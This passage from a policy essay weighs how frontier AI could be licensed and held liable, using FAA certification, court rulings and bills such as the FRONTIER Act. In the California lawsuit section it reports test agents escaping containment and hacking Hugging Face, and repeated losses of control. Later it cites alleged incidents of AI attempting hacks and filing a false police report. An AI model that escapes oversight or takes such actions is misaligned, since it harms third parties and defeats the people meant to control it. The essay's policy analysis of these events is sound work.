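The FAA certified aircraft for decades mostly without political favoritism, even though its administrator had no protection from removal. The likely reason is that the law limits the administrator's discretion. An applicant who meets the requirements has a right to a type certificate, so an administrator who refused one to a president's enemy would have to name the rule that the airplane broke. The *Slaughter* ruling does not prevent Congress from writing similar limits for AI. But nobody yet has comparable rules for frontier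 models, and an official who applies a vague standard can disguise a political decision as a technical one.

### Opposite lessons from the same events

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, does not want federal officials to decide which AI models are approved. Three days before he wrote, Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and Gadinis thought the post showed what any AI agency would become. He noted that proposals from Bernie Sanders on the left and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, would both give power to an official the president could fire at will.

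Gadinis prefers the way accountants set their rules. The profession founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it like a club for a quarter of a century. After American regulators refused to recognize the committee's rules, a board replaced it in 2001, and full-time board members had to give up their ties to firms. In 2009, a group of securities regulators gained a say in who sits on the board, but not in what it decides. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis would have a similar body write requirements for AI developers and have auditors check compliance. He argues that the companies have already built much of what they need, including safety frameworks and review committees, and lack only an independent check.

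But accounting standards are powerful because governments require companies to follow them. In the United States, the SEC enforces the rules, and the president can now remove its commissioners at will too. Private auditors also failed at Enron, whose accounts Arthur Andersen approved, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect audit firms. A standards body also could not take a dangerous model offline. Someone in government would still need that power, which the Commerce Department has already claimed.

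Juan Londoño (2026) opposes an "FDA for AI" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He expects such an agency would succumb to regulatory capture and political pressure. But he thinks the informal system is worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, under a law passed by Congress, and give reasons that a company can contest. Under the informal system, Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence it had only heard about. Londoño asks Congress for a statute that limits officials to significant risks and puts checks on their power.

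On that point he is close to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who otherwise wants much more federal oversight. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock argued that even if Fable was dangerous, the government should not have had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and without due process for the company. He also wants officials to start building expertise now, since an agency cannot acquire it in the middle of a crisis. In a letter of August 3, five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) similarly asked the administration for its standards, legal authority and appeals process, and called for a public framework in law. They warned that customers who could lose an American model overnight might switch to Chinese ones.

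The events of June support Bullock's side on one point, since Anthropic had to get a license even though no licensing agency had been created. Gadinis's warning still applies to whatever Congress passes, because a new statute could give a president another power to abuse without removing the existing ones.

### Approving models and free speech

Some opponents also argue that requiring approval for a model violates the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. Londoño thinks political retaliation is a particular risk for AI because people use it to create expressive content. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release.

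The Supreme Court has allowed licensing of some expression under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down Maryland's procedure for approving films and held that a censor must prove that a film is not protected by the First Amendment, act within a short, fixed time and get a prompt ruling from a court. If judges treated a model like a film, an AI licensing law that required the developer to prove safety and set no deadline for the agency would fail at least the first two of these tests.

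Courts might not stop a licensing agency from blocking a model on free speech grounds. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, because officials had too much discretion and the rules lacked safeguards. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. That same year the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, accepting a national security reason that did not depend on what users said.

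A narrow law would be easier to defend. An agency that tests whether a model can break into a power company's computers regulates something close to conduct. Testing whether a model explains how to make a pathogen is closer to judging content, although the government would have a very strong reason to do it. An agency that could refuse a model for spreading "misinformation" would be the hardest to defend and the most tempting for a president to use. Publishing weights may get more protection than selling access to a model, since others can study the published file.

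The First Amendment also limits informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. A developer could cite that decision to challenge a secret demand that its model give political answers friendlier to the government, but it would have to prove the threat and be willing to sue the government that would review its next model.

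### What the exclusivity clause would change

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most developed attempt to replace the administration's discretion with a procedure. It provides for emergency orders to address an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would make them the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model on that ground. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to that section of the bill. An action outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask a federal court in Washington to stop it.

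| | What happened to Anthropic in June 2026 | What the FRONTIER Act would require |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Evidence | A letter without specifics and verbal accounts of a jailbreak | A stated basis for the order, and at a hearing, all the information the secretary relied on |
| Way out | Private negotiation | Criteria for ending the order, written into it |
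| Telling Congress | Members wrote to the department with questions | A copy of the order within three days |

The procedure would have helped Anthropic less than it appears from the table, because the restrictions lasted only 18 days. If the company had requested a hearing on the first day, the department could have taken until July 12 to rule, 12 days after it actually lifted the controls. The secretary must publish final orders and decisions to rescind an order, but not the provisional order that comes first. Ordinary court review also begins only with a final order. A secretary could therefore block a model for up to 45 days and let the order lapse without facing ordinary court review.

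The bill does let courts hear claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether they could hear a developer who accepted that the power was constitutional but claimed that the secretary had used it as punishment. Judges might allow the case because they are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

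A bigger gap is that the exclusivity clause depends on the reason for the restriction. It applies when officials act "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the June 12 directive cited foreign military intelligence. Lutnick could have argued that he was preventing espionage, not a catastrophe, and that export law still applied. Anthropic would have replied that the worry was cyberattacks, which can be catastrophic, and a court would have had to decide the real reason. Congress could extend the clause to any restriction based on what a model can do, while preserving ordinary export rules for chips and weights. That would make the clause harder to evade, but might leave the government without a way to respond to a danger nobody foresaw.

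The bill also does little to insulate the decision from politics. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary for AI security, whereas the head of the FAA needs Senate confirmation. The secretary would have to consult this official before finding that a model was dangerous, but could ignore the advice. Congress could require Senate confirmation for the under secretary, or at least require that any disagreement between the two be published.

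Anthropic suggests holding equally capable models to the same standards, a rule aimed more directly at favoritism. The five senators similarly asked the administration for criteria that distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger and apply equally to comparable developers. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress vote to override a restriction. This could protect a popular company from an unfair order, but a company with good lobbyists might also use it to avoid a justified restriction.

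The request to OpenAI is the hardest case for all of these plans. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers any official action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a request backed by a threat. But declaring a request unenforceable changes nothing for a company that has already agreed to it. The senators asked how the administration records its requests for changes from developers, including informal requests. Requiring the administration to put every such request in writing and report it to Congress would cover cases that no company wants to take to court.

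## Whether a license should protect developers from lawsuits

A developer whose model had passed a federal review would want the approval to count in its favor if the model later caused harm and the victims sued. Congress would have to decide how much it should count. Federal approval gives fairly little protection against lawsuits in aviation, but makers of some medical devices can use it to defeat most suits over their designs.

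### Lawsuits over approved aircraft

Boeing's type certificate for the 737 MAX did not protect it from lawsuits by the families of the people who died in the two crashes. In November 2021, the company accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in an agreement with victims' families, who gave up claims for punitive damages in return. Under the U.S. Code, a remedy in the aviation statute "is in addition to any other remedies provided by law", so victims can usually still sue under state law.

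The leading case on approved designs, *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation*, concerns a carburetor. In July 2005 David Sikkelee rented a Cessna and crashed just after taking off from Brevard, North Carolina. He died, and his brother was severely injured. His widow, Jill, argued that vibration had loosened the screws joining the carburetor's two halves and let fuel leak out. The FAA had approved the engine, including that carburetor, in 1966. In 1971 it told the engine's maker, Lycoming, about sixteen cases of loose screws, and by 1972 it had forwarded 45 reports, according to Judge Shwartz's appeals court opinion (2018). Lycoming told mechanics to check the screws and replace leaking gaskets, but reports were still coming in during 2004, the year before the crash.

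In 2014 a trial judge ruled that the type certificate itself showed that Lycoming had met the federal standard of care. The appeals court reversed the ruling in 2016. Judge Krause wrote that Congress must clearly express its intent to displace an entire field of state law, and that it had not done so for aircraft designs. The aviation statute refers to "minimum standards", and the court treated a type certificate as a baseline, according to the law firm Kreindler's *Third Circuit Limits Scope on Federal Preemption in Aviation Cases*. The FAA's rules for manufacturers are also so technical and part-specific that a jury could hardly turn them into a general test of reasonable care.

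The FAA had wanted somewhat more protection for manufacturers. In a brief that Hoffman (2016) describes, the agency argued that nobody should be able to sue over a specific design feature it had expressly approved, but that the type certificate alone would not block a suit over a choice it had left to the manufacturer.

Lycoming then argued that it could not have changed the carburetor without the FAA's permission. The court rejected that defense in 2018 because Lycoming had no clear evidence that the FAA would have refused. The agency had already let the company change the way it secured the same bolts. The law firm Jones Day (2018) considered the ruling narrow and thought manufacturers should keep raising the defense. Thirteen years after the crash, no jury had yet decided whether the carburetor caused it.

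Federal law gives airlines more protection from claims about how they operate flights. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), a case about seatbelts and warnings to passengers, the same appeals court held that federal safety standards displace state ones, according to the legal site JD Supra. Injured passengers can still win damages, but only if they show that the airline failed to meet a federal standard. If courts treated AI the same way, a hospital that followed federal rules on supervising a model might have a better defense than the company that trained it.

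Congress gave makers of small aircraft a different kind of protection, based on a product's age. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims over an aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats once it is 18 years old, unless it was flying a scheduled passenger service. A replacement part gets its own 18-year period. The act does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly hid relevant safety information from the FAA, and it does not bar claims by people on the ground. Judge Krause saw this law as further evidence that approval does not block lawsuits, since Congress would have had little reason to limit claims that were already barred.

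A similar limit for AI would have to be much shorter than 18 years to make any difference to a developer that replaces its models every year or two. It would be harder to apply to published weights, since people could still be using copies decades later.

Victims have almost no chance of recovering money from the FAA. In 1973 a fire in the lavatory of a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 killed 123 people near Paris. The airline and victims' families sued the US government for approving a design whose waste bin failed to contain fires. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government was immune because officials had used their discretion in deciding how closely to check manufacturers' work. The government can still be liable if an official breaks a mandatory rule, such as a requirement to obtain certain test data before approval.

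The same immunity would probably cover an AI agency that chose to spot-check developers' tests and missed a dangerous model. If a license also protected the developer, the victims might have nobody to sue except the attacker.

### Devices, drugs and nuclear plants

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was opening Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The FDA had approved the catheter, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue over its design or labeling. The medical device law bars states from adding to federal safety requirements, and the Court reasoned that a jury verdict against an approved design would add to them. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that violates the FDA's requirements.

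For medical devices, protection from lawsuits depends on a demanding review. The Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each device that went through full approval, but only about 20 on each one it cleared for being similar to an older product. Patients can generally sue over devices cleared for similarity. On the same principle, an AI agency that had only read a developer's paperwork would have little basis for shielding that developer from lawsuits.

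The Court reached the opposite result for brand-name drugs. Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court upheld a verdict of more than $6 million because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's approval. Congress had also not written a clause for drugs like the one that protects device makers.

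An AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers is closer to Wyeth than to Medtronic, since it can tighten a filter within hours of learning about a danger. The developer would have a stronger claim to protection if its license forbade changes without the agency's approval, but that rule would also keep dangerous models in use longer. Congress could let developers add safeguards immediately and require approval only for removing them.

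The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 takes a third approach to nuclear plants. Victims of a serious accident do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Operators carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that total, and Congress would decide whether taxpayers should pay the rest. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion, nearly twelve times the American total.

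An AI pool would help people who can prove that a model contributed to an attack but not that its developer was negligent. It would also give developers a financial reason to watch one another. But if five companies each promised $20 billion, the total of $100 billion would be less than 1% of the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

### The economics of regulation and liability

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard analysis in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work well when companies know more than officials about their risks, because the threat of damages makes companies use that knowledge. They also spare the government the cost of supervising companies that never cause accidents. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims would often fail to bring or win a case. Both arguments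 apply to frontier AI, since developers know their models best but could not pay for a catastrophe.

Shavell concluded that society should often use both, and a simple calculation shows why. A company that cares only about its costs will buy a safeguard if

cost < (reduction in the chance of an accident) × (damages it expects to pay)

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, but the company would pay only $4 billion because many victims could not prove their cases. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut the annual chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. It would save society an average of $100 million a year but save the company only $40 million, so the company wouldn't buy it unless an agency required it to.

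Now suppose the company's engineers think of another safeguard, unknown to the agency. It costs $10 million a year and cuts the remaining chance from 1% to 0.5%, which saves the company an average of $20 million. If the company can still be sued, it will buy the safeguard. If obeying the agency's rules makes it immune, it has no financial reason to spend the $10 million, and society loses an average benefit of $50 million a year.

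Unless a statute settles the matter, American courts usually let a jury treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. Breaking the regulation can be enough by itself to establish negligence. An AI license would therefore help a careful developer somewhat even if Congress gave license holders no special protection.

People who favor a safe harbor, which would protect a developer that met stated requirements, doubt that juries judge designs well. In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a jury sees the person a device has injured but not the patients it has helped. A model that sometimes gives bad medical advice may also save many lives, and juries in different states could reach opposite conclusions about it. A developer that feared those verdicts might withdraw a useful product or refuse to sell it to hospitals. But this argument is weaker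 for catastrophes, since the people killed in a pandemic may have benefited little from the model that helped cause it.

A safe harbor can also persuade companies to accept a review they could otherwise refuse. After the September 11 attacks, Congress worried that fear of lawsuits would discourage companies from selling security technology. The SAFETY Act of 2002 let companies submit such products to the Department of Homeland Security, which could limit the companies' liability for terrorist attacks if it approved the products. Congress could offer the same bargain only to AI developers that give inspectors full access to their models and internal tests.

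If the license is compulsory, however, developers do not need an incentive to apply. Protection from lawsuits would then mainly serve to win the industry's support for the law, and victims would bear the cost. It might still encourage candor if developers lost their protection whenever they hid a bad test result, much as makers of small aircraft lose theirs when they conceal defects from the FAA.

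### What the AI proposals would do

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 proposed licensing AI developers while still allowing lawsuits against them. It would have made clear that AI companies could not rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Senate Bill 813, introduced in California in 2025 by state senator Jerry McNerney, came closer to a safe harbor. The state would have recognized private bodies that certify AI developers or models, and certification would have given a developer an advantage in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. Certification was voluntary, so the legal advantage was the main reason to apply. That advantage might also have encouraged developers to choose the most lenient certifier, in which case victims would have lost some of their power to sue and received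 less in return.

The RISE Act, a US Senate bill introduced in June 2025 by Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would ask much less of developers. It would protect a developer from many lawsuits over mistakes its AI makes when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model and keep it up to date, but nobody would have to approve the model or even test it. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis would normally have to sue the doctor, who could read about the model's known weaknesses but would have no practical way to find new ones.

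A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 includes a narrower safe harbor. The law bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, and a company can defend itself by showing that it found its own violation through testing or followed a recognized federal framework for managing risk. That defense applies to the state's penalties under the act, not to ordinary injury suits.

Anthropic rejected safe harbors in its June framework. It wrote that obeying federal rules should not give a developer immunity or even a presumption against liability under state law. It also wanted Congress to preserve the claims people can already bring under state statutes and court decisions. David Sacks later accused the company of seeking the opposite.

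The FRONTIER Act would not give developers immunity either, though it would protect licensed inspectors. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, victims of a catastrophe could sue an inspector only for death or serious physical injury that the inspector caused through willful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases, and could not demand documents until a judge had considered any early motion to dismiss. An inspector that had followed the bill and the department's rules would not be liable. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the law that shields makers of pandemic vaccines.

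Suppose an inspector knowingly ignored a model's hacking skills to keep a client, and the model then did $5 billion of damage without injuring anyone. The businesses that lost money could not recover any of their losses from the inspector. The government would have to revoke the inspector's license, and lying to federal officials is already a crime. Read literally, though, the immunity covers only harm from a catastrophic risk, which for property damage means at least $1 billion, so the same businesses might be able to sue over a $900 million attack.

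Inspectors need some protection from lawsuits. A small testing firm could not pay the damages from a disaster, and insurers might refuse to cover them, so few qualified firms would apply for a license without protection. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which the manufacturer is liable and the government's inspectors are not. But FAA engineers don't earn more when a manufacturer is pleased with their work. Lawsuits were an important penalty for the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before 2008. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle cases brought by the Justice Department and several states. Congress could require inspectors to carry insurance and limit their liability to the amount of their coverage, so that they would still risk more than the loss of their license.

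### What a license would have changed in California

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which apply to any business. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of it from Hugging Face. The company has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

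Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

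Financial penalties alone might not deter OpenAI. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control would cost about $200,000 if a court counted each as one violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses like this one, based on the catastrophe that might have happened. Under his proposal, if an incident that did $10 million of damage had carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the developer would owe an extra $1 billion. But the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual damages, or $90 million in this example.

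A development license, which would have covered these tests, could have required stronger isolation and constant monitoring. The agency could have stopped the tests immediately and obtained records more easily. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. A licensed company that answered its regulator this way would risk losing permission to train models.

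If that license had come with protection like a device maker's, OpenAI would have argued that the agency had approved its test environment. That defense would probably have failed if OpenAI broke its own internal policies, as Bonta alleges, because a license would probably have made such policies binding. The protection would have mattered more if OpenAI had done everything the agency required and the agents had escaped anyway. Hugging Face would then have had to bear its own losses, although it had no part in the tests and no way to prevent them.

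The FRONTIER Act would not block most of California's case, because it preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers. It is less clear what the court could order OpenAI to do, because the bill overrides state rules on audits, disclosures and incident reports, including any "order" that gives developers new duties on those subjects. A judge could probably still tell OpenAI to build a more secure test environment. If the judge told it to hire an independent auditor, OpenAI could argue that federal law overrides that order, and Bonta would answer that the judge was only enforcing a general law.

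Other suits against OpenAI concern harms that a review for catastrophic risks would not examine. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida sued the company and Sam Altman in June for negligence, strict liability and other claims over ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed coordinated complaints on October 14. Those states allege that the chatbot hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide, Boone reported. A certificate based on tests for hacking and biological weapons should have no bearing on these cases. The FAA's proposal in the *Sikkelee* case would protect a manufacturer only on the specific features that the agency had examined and approved, which is a sensible limit for any AI safe harbor.

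Some plaintiffs are asking judges to make decisions that a licensing agency would make. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves to sue under this law. If the groups meet that requirement, a state judge without a technical staff will have to decide whether five companies may keep training frontier models.

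## Whether certification slowed aircraft design, and what that implies for AI

Critics of the FAA argue that it made flying safer but stopped aircraft from improving in other ways. Airliners still have the tubular bodies and swept wings of the 1960s, and they fly no faster than they did then. If requiring approval before sale held back aircraft design, a similar agency for AI might hold back AI development.

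Mislav Tolusic, of the venture capital firm Marlinspike, argues that FAA regulation has slowed innovation and in some cases stopped it. FEE's *How the FAA Is Keeping Flying Cars in Science Fiction* (2024), by the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, puts most of the blame on the requirement that manufacturers get the FAA's approval before they sell a new aircraft design. Carmakers, by contrast, answer for their designs afterward. Both men are writing only about aviation. Adam Thierer, who opposes licensing AI, has made the same complaint about the FAA. "That's not the way innovation happens," he told Reason (2016) about drone companies having to wait for the agency's permission.

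### Why small airplanes stagnated

The critics' best evidence comes from small airplanes. Cessna delivered its first 172, a four-seat piston airplane, in 1956 and still makes the model. A new one costs more than $400,000, according to the pilots' journal Air Facts. Button (2014) told Congress that small planes were about 40 years old on average. Most piston airplanes still burn leaded gasoline, which the government banned for ordinary cars in 1996. GAMI, a small Oklahoma company, spent about 12 years getting the FAA to approve an unleaded fuel for the whole piston fleet. It succeeded in 2022, but some owners then complained that the fuel damaged their paint and sealant. The long review delayed a public health benefit and still left some doubts about the product.

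American manufacturers shipped 17,811 private and business airplanes in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. Tabarrok attributes the decline to when the government enforces its rules. He notes that the safety rules for cars are longer than those for small airplanes, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. Because the FAA approves an airplane beforehand, it gets blamed for crashes but rarely for airplanes that nobody built, which makes it cautious.

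The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Manufacturers already needed type certificates while shipments grew from under 4,000 in 1950 to their peak in 1978. Eli Dourado, in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, also blames certification, but he dates the government's major tightening of the rules to 1945 and 1965, before the industry's best years. The basic requirement for approval had not changed when shipments fell by 85% between 1978 and 1983, and several other causes contributed to that fall.

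| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel prices and interest rates | Oil prices more than doubled from 1978 to 1980, and banks' prime lending rate passed 20% | Shipments kept falling after both came down |
| Lawsuits | Insurance costs soared, and shipments tripled after Congress limited lawsuits | Shipments recovered to only about a sixth of their peak |
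| A shrinking market | Old airplanes last for decades, and the number of American pilots fell from 827,000 in 1980 to about 600,000 in 2013 | High prices for new airplanes may have driven some pilots away |
| Certification | Few new designs appeared, and new equipment was expensive to approve | The industry grew for decades while it needed approval |

The evidence is clearest for lawsuits. FEE reports that the industry's liability insurance premiums rose from $24 million to $210 million within a few years. Spread over the 2,000 airplanes a year that manufacturers were selling by the mid-1980s, $210 million would add about $100,000 to the cost of each one. Manufacturers were using revenue from a few new airplanes to insure tens of thousands of old ones, so each fall in sales left fewer new airplanes to cover the premiums. Cessna stopped making piston airplanes in 1986, and the magazine Flying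 attributes the slump to liability and changes in tax law. Cessna resumed production in 1996, after Congress barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. American shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000, even though manufacturers still needed the same certificates.

Certification probably did more to prevent a full recovery than to cause the collapse. If approval of a new design costs $50 million, a manufacturer that expects to sell 500 airplanes has to recover $100,000 from each buyer, while a carmaker that sells 500,000 cars has to recover only $100. In a small market, it's therefore cheaper to keep making the airplane that already has a certificate. The cost of approval also affects the prices of instruments. In 2016 Garmin sold its G5, a small electronic flight display, for $1,199 to owners of amateur-built airplanes and $2,149 to owners of certified ones.

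Max Tabarrok would keep the safety standards and enforce them after sale, as the government does with cars. Ben Sclair, replying in General Aviation News (2024), predicted that insurers and investors would still demand much the same airplanes, but he expected faster innovation.

### Airliners and the speed of sound

Tolusic points out that the Boeing 707, designed in the 1950s, cruised at 525 knots, while the 787 cruises at 488. Boeing's airliners slowed down to save fuel, not because regulators required it. Drag rises steeply as an airplane approaches the speed of sound, so flying slightly slower can save a lot. In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to 98% of the speed of sound. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped it and designed the 787.

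Development costs have also risen. Tolusic reports that, in 2004 dollars, the DC-6 of the 1940s cost $144 million to develop, the 707 $1.3 billion and the 787 $13.4 billion. But the ninefold increase from the DC-6 to the 707 came before the FAA began work at the end of 1958, and the tenfold increase from the 707 to the 787 took half a century. The totals also include the cost of engineering much more complicated aircraft, so they don't show how much of the increase came from certification.

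The familiar shape of airliners isn't good evidence against the FAA either. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and the US Air Force's C-17 transport didn't need its approval, yet both have a tubular body and swept wings. A round tube contains cabin pressure with little weight and is easy to lengthen when an airline wants more seats. A blended-wing airplane, whose body merges into its wings, might burn much less fuel. Tolusic is right that uncertainty about how to certify one gives Boeing a reason not to risk billions on it, but that reason is one of several.

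The ban on supersonic flight over land is a clearer case of a rule blocking a technology. The FAA issued it in 1973 to protect people from sonic booms, the thunder-like noise from an aircraft's shock waves. The ban was an operating rule about noise, separate from the safety rules for type certificates, and the FAA certified Concorde in 1979. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency banned supersonic speed over land. It acknowledged at the time that airplanes might someday fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

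Blake Scholl, whose company Boom is developing a supersonic airliner, says the American ban on overland supersonic flight "banned progress in flight". He thinks manufacturers could otherwise have started with small business jets. He has an obvious interest in lifting the ban, but the ban did close the American overland market even to quieter designs. In January 2025 his company's test airplane broke the sound barrier over California without a boom audible on the ground.

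Economics and engineering also kept supersonic travel from growing. Airlines could always fly supersonically over the ocean, but only two operated Concorde, with 14 airplanes between them. The Regulatory Review's *Planning for the Return of Supersonic Commercial Aviation* attributes Concorde's retirement in 2003 to the fatal crash of 2000 and a fall in passenger numbers after the September 11 attacks. The Soviet Union flew a supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, over land, but withdrew it from passenger service in 1978 after 55 flights. In 2018 the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new supersonic airliners would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic ones.

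In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by December 3, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The agency published its proposal on July 2, 2026, about seven months late, and took comments until August 17. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure of the boom at the ground. Concorde's boom was almost 18 times as strong, so its supersonic flights over land would still have been illegal. A noise limit protects the public as well as a speed limit does, and it rewards engineers who find a way to fly quietly.

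### Fuel, engines and fatal accidents

Airliners have improved greatly in ways passengers can't see from the gate. The same council found that new airliners in 2014 burned, on average, about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometer than those in 1968. They also became quieter. The FAA estimates that the number of Americans living with significant aircraft noise fell from about 7 million in the mid-1970s to about 440,000 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose almost fivefold.

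The FAA had a measure of engine reliability, and it loosened a restriction on two-engine airliners as the evidence improved. In 1953 the government generally kept these planes within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. The FAA began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, and in 2014 it approved the 787 for 330. To qualify for the 180-minute limit, an engine type has to average no more than about one shutdown in 50,000 hours. The longer limits let airlines cross oceans with two engines instead of four, which saved fuel.

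Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated that passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a drop in risk by a factor of about 39. Better training, air traffic control and weather forecasts contributed, so the drop can't all be attributed to certification. The figures rule out the claim that certification froze the technology, but they can't be used to estimate how fast airplanes would have improved under lighter rules.

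### Airplanes that skip type certification

Homebuilt airplanes are a partial test of what happens without FAA approval of a design. Americans can build their own airplanes, often from kits, and fly them as "experimental" aircraft. The FAA doesn't require a type certificate or compliance with a particular design standard. It restricts them mainly to protect other aircraft and people on the ground, and owners may not carry paying passengers.

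These airplanes have been a source of new ideas. Burt Rutan's VariEze, which flew in 1975, had a composite body and a small wing at the front, and amateurs built hundreds of them. Dourado notes that builders of experimental aircraft used composites for decades before Boeing made most of the 787 from them. Cirrus began as a kit company and in 1998 got FAA certification for the SR20, a composite airplane with a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground. Another company had developed such parachutes for ultralights, which are tiny aircraft that need no certificate.

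Most amateur-built airplanes are conventional, however, even though their designs don't have to be certified. The most popular kits come from Van's Aircraft in Oregon, whose customers have completed more than 11,000 airplanes. Most of these are metal airplanes with piston engines. They are faster than a Cessna 172, but a pilot from 1960 would recognize nearly everything about them except the instruments.

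Amateur-built aircraft are also more dangerous. In a 2012 study, the NTSB found that they made up almost 10% of the American general aviation fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. Their rate of fatal accidents per aircraft was about 2.4 times that of the rest of the fleet. Some of this gap comes from amateur construction and from pilots flying an unfamiliar airplane, so the gap overstates the effect of certifying the design.

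Light-sport aircraft are a more useful comparison for AI policy. Since 2004, manufacturers have been able to sell these small airplanes without type certificates if they follow consensus standards and declare that each airplane complies. Dourado reports that in most years experimental aircraft have been about twice as deadly per flight-hour as light-sport ones, though similar people fly both for similar purposes. Standards may therefore provide much of the safety benefit even if no official approves the design. But until recently light-sport airplanes were limited to two seats and a top speed of 120 knots, so they are weak evidence about airliners.

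Comparing countries would help show whether certification slowed aircraft design, but Dourado says that governments coordinate their aviation rules through a UN agency and that most countries' rules closely resemble the American ones. Drones are a partial exception. Tolusic notes that Zipline, a California company, has delivered by drone in Rwanda since 2016 and in Ghana since 2019, while its American service was still limited to three states when he wrote. Delivering blood to a clinic in rural Rwanda is probably more valuable than delivering takeout to an American suburb, and there are fewer aircraft for a drone to hit. Even so, Zipline had made hundreds of thousands of flights abroad before it could offer a national service in the United States.

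### What the FAA's own reforms did

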